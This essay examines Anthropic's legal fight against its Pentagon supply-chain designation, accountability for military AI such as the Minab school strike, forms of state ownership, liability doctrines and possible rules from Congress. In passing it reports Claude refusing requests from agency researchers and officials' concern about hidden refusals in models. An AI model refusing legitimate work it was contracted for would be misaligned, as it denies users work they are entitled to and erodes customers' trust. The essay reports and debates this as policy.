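The California case concerned an older procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

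The Washington case concerned a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the government didn't have to show hostile intent, and that Anthropic's training of Claude could itself constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

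The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin's order describes how Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and she found no sign that anyone there suspected malice. The refusals are weak evidence that the military version would fail in battle, but the judges asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and they deferred to him on national security.

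The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit decided that he was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. On the appeals court's view, the Pentagon may treat a supplier's insistence on limits as a security risk, although the supplier is free to criticise the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

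On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

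Unless the full court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation. The Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, but they don't have to until a contracting officer tells them in writing. Anthropic's victory in August therefore gives suppliers that refuse the Pentagon much less protection than it first seemed to.

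### Four questions, and a school in Iran

People who call for "accountable" military AI may want any of several things, and a reform can deliver one without the others. It helps to ask four questions:

1. Who sets the permitted uses?
2. Who can see what was done?
3. Who can refuse?
4. Who answers for wrongful harm?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about who decides how the military uses AI and who can refuse a use. The war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, is a better test of whether anyone can find out what happened and whether anyone is held responsible for it.

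On the first day of the war, 28 February, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 150 people had died, most of them children. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed out-of-date targeting data. The school stood beside a naval base and had once been part of it.

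Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to choose the target. The military had confirmed that it was using AI in the war and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That doesn't answer the question, because a human can approve a target that software has suggested. The March reports did not establish whether an AI system had put the school on a list, failed to detect that the data was old, or played no part.

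It is similarly unclear what Claude did in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Axios reports that the military used Claude through Palantir, but not what for. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns about this with Palantir, but Amodei denied it. Two organisations with direct knowledge of the contract disagree about whether the conversation happened, so the public has little hope of learning how the model was used.

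Anthropic's red lines would not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab, because the victims were foreign and, by the military's account, humans approved the targets. Both companies' contracts allow AI to help a person choose whom to attack abroad, and most wrongful harm from military AI in the next few years will probably come from that use.

### What each form of ownership would change

The table applies the four questions to military use under each form of state involvement. The first row describes the present arrangement.

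| Form | Who sets the permitted uses | Who can see what was done | Who can refuse | Who answers for wrongful harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private supplier, as now | The Pentagon and the supplier, by contract | The Pentagon, its inspector general and some members of Congress | The supplier, at the risk of exclusion | The government within narrow limits, and sometimes the supplier |
| Minority stake without votes | As now | As now | As now | As now |
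| Golden share | As now, unless the veto covers military contracts | As now | The supplier, unless the veto covers refusals | As now |
| Half stake with votes | The Pentagon and a board that is half public | As now, though public directors could ask the supplier for more | The supplier, if the public directors don't block it | As now, with half the supplier's losses falling on the public |
| Compelled production | The government, as far as the law allows | As now | The supplier, mainly by going to court | As now, but the supplier has an extra defence |
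| Full takeover or centralised project | The government | Officials, inspectors and some members of Congress | Individual staff and soldiers | The government, within narrow limits |
| Public laboratory beside private ones | The government for its own models, contracts for the rest | As now | Private suppliers, though the government needs them less | The government, or sometimes a private supplier |

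More public ownership generally gives the government more power to decide how AI is used and leaves fewer people who can refuse. It barely changes what outsiders can see. A non-voting stake of the kind OpenAI reportedly discussed changes none of these, so it is misleading to present it as a way to control military AI.

### Nobody left to say no

Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate legal person with its own money, lawyers and constitutional rights. A full takeover would remove them all. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for constitutional purposes, because Congress had created it for public aims and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A state-owned Anthropic with a similar structure could hardly claim that the government had violated its freedom of speech, which was its most important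 argument in California.

The company's independence also helped the public learn about the dispute. The press reported the ultimatum at once, but the emails between Amodei and Michael and the four-page memo that justified the designation are public largely because Anthropic sued. If the head of a state laboratory had objected to the same demand, Hegseth could have replaced him and classified the correspondence.

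Some people inside a state laboratory could still refuse. Soldiers must disobey clearly illegal orders, and engineers can resign. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But someone who resigns from a secret project usually can't explain why in public, and individuals find it much harder than companies to pay for a long lawsuit.

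The models can also refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and it still declines them after delivery. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there might be red lines in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is reasonable for any model whose training a customer can't inspect. If the state owned the laboratory, officials could examine the training and remove refusals that endangered soldiers, but they could also remove refusals that protected civilians.

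### Secrets under either owner

The same secrecy rules apply to classified work whether civil servants or contractors do it. Like officials, contractors' staff need security clearances and can go to prison for disclosing secrets. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would harm national security, even when it isn't the defendant.

The leading case on this privilege began with a military plane crash in 1948 that killed three civilian engineers. Their widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court, without reading the report, allowed the air force to withhold it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret. In 2010 an appeals court used the same privilege to dismiss a case that five men had brought against a private company, a Boeing subsidiary. They said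 it had arranged the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured.

Nationalising OpenAI would probably reveal little about the use of its AI in war, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material. It would open up some of the company's other work. The Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, including corporations that the government controls, but not from ordinary private companies, so journalists could ask a nationalised OpenAI for its safety tests or its dealings with advertisers.

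Independent access to the records of how soldiers used the models would be the most useful improvement. The government version of Claude already produces risk scores. Congress could require the Pentagon to keep these scores with the requests and outputs, and to give all of these records to an inspector who doesn't report to the commanders involved. It could require this whether the model came from Anthropic, OpenAI or a state laboratory.

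### Who can be sued

Under sovereign immunity, a government can't be sued unless it agrees. Congress allowed many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but excluded claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime. Claims by the families in Minab would fail on both grounds. The Pentagon can offer payments voluntarily and discipline its own people. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime.

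Private suppliers don't have sovereign immunity, but they have a substitute. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created the government contractor defence. A supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

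- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Nobody knows how courts would apply this to AI. Developers can't specify in detail what a general-purpose model will do, so a company that sold the Pentagon its ordinary product might fail the first condition. It would have a better defence if the Pentagon had ordered a special version without safeguards. Anthropic would have a good argument on the third condition too, because Amodei warned in emails that Claude wasn't safe for autonomous warfare. If the company had then given in, those warnings could have helped protect it from lawsuits.

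If the government compelled production, the company would have another defence, because the Defense Production Act shields those who obey orders issued under it from liability for the results. Companies can still end up paying. The manufacturers of Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide used in Vietnam, produced it under government orders. They settled with American veterans for $180 million in 1984, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't have to reimburse two of the manufacturers.

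A partial government stake wouldn't give an AI company the government's immunity from lawsuits. The Supreme Court decided in 1824 that a bank could be sued even though the state of Georgia owned shares in it. After a full takeover, Congress could allow lawsuits against the company, as it did for the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. But when the Supreme Court let an injured fisherman sue the authority over a fallen power line in 2019, it left open the possibility of immunity for activities that only governments carry out, which would presumably include choosing targets in a war.

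Public ownership would tend to remove a possible defendant without making the government easier to sue. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, a private contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. The case took 16 years, and the plaintiffs would have had much less chance against the government.

### The people, the Pentagon and the supplier

Ackerman sees AI as a weapon that no self-governing public can leave in private hands. That principle is hard to dispute, since no democracy lets a private citizen keep a nuclear bomb, however careful he promises to be, and the public does not elect Altman or Amodei. Ackerman also worries that the AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State.

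Ackerman's remedy is less convincing, because confiscation would give the models to the same defence and intelligence agencies that he distrusts. Americans would own the models as they own the country's nuclear missiles, which they can't inspect and which the president can launch without asking Congress. Ackerman would need to add rules about use and disclosure to give the public control.

The Pentagon also appeals to democracy. Hegseth told Amodei that none of the department's suppliers would ever have a veto over it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call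 them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the proposal was unworkable, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

But the Pentagon had accepted the red lines when it first bought Claude, and it could have bought from someone else. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, agreeing to the two limits would hardly have restricted it. The Pentagon's best reply is that it was defending a principle, since a supplier that can forbid two uses may later forbid more.

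The weakest part of the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" position is the word "lawful". Congress has passed few laws about military AI, so much of what counts as lawful depends on directives and legal opinions that the executive writes for itself, some of them secret. An elected government is entitled to decide how its military uses AI, but this standard leaves nearly every decision to the executive branch.

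One argument for a supplier's veto is that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI surveillance, so a supplier's limits matter. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil-liberties groups, made this argument when they asked to support Anthropic in ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

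A veto of this kind is fragile, however. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, and Axios reported that xAI had already signed up for classified work. Companies can also give in secretly. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. As private companies they could have ended the programme by refusing, but none did in those 30 years, and the public found out only when Congress investigated.

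A company can also refuse for bad reasons. Elon Musk refused a military use too when he withheld Starlink during a Ukrainian attack, and many people who admire Anthropic's refusal dislike his. Defending one refusal but not the other is difficult without a rule about which uses a supplier may refuse, and a company shouldn't write that rule.

### Rules from Congress

Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or Anthropic. He argues that if Congress had already legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten the company. He supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so he evidently doesn't think a company should have to give way while Congress does nothing.

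Congress is the best body to set the permitted military uses of AI. Its members are elected, they can hear from soldiers and engineers, and their rules would bind every supplier, so a company couldn't win a contract by offering weaker limits than its competitor. The same rules would apply to a state laboratory, so Congress doesn't have to decide who should own AI companies first.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and a December 2024 law requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law stops the Pentagon from changing the policy.

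Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, proposed firmer limits in her AI Guardrails Act of March 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would put both of Anthropic's red lines into law. It will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it.

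Surveillance also needs a law that covers other agencies as well as the Pentagon. AI makes it easy to combine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers into a profile of almost anyone. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect, but the Senate never passed it. Such a law would protect privacy better than a ban on "mass surveillance" that left officials to define the term.

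The defence bill is the most likely route for any of this because Congress passes one every year. Congress had still not finished the fiscal 2027 bill at the start of December. Lau and colleagues report that, in the new Congress, Democrats and outside groups plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance.

Trump could veto a separate bill on military AI. Congress would have more leverage if it attached conditions to the defence budget, such as forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on weapons that select and kill people without human approval. He would then have to veto the whole budget to block them. He might sign the budget and then claim that a condition interfered with his powers as commander in chief, but his case would be weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

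Even a clear law can fail if nobody can check whether officials obey it. In 1984 Congress banned military aid to the Contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua. White House staff secretly continued the aid for two years, and the operation became public after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured one of its crew. Misuse of an AI model might leave no physical evidence, so a ban on particular uses would depend on inspectors being able to read the usage records.

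Congress could also create a fund to compensate civilians harmed by strikes in which AI helped to choose the target, and require payment when an inquiry finds American forces at fault. Families would not have to prove which model was involved or who owned it, something they could rarely do. Congress might resist paying foreign victims, but the fund would cost far less than buying even a small stake in an AI company.
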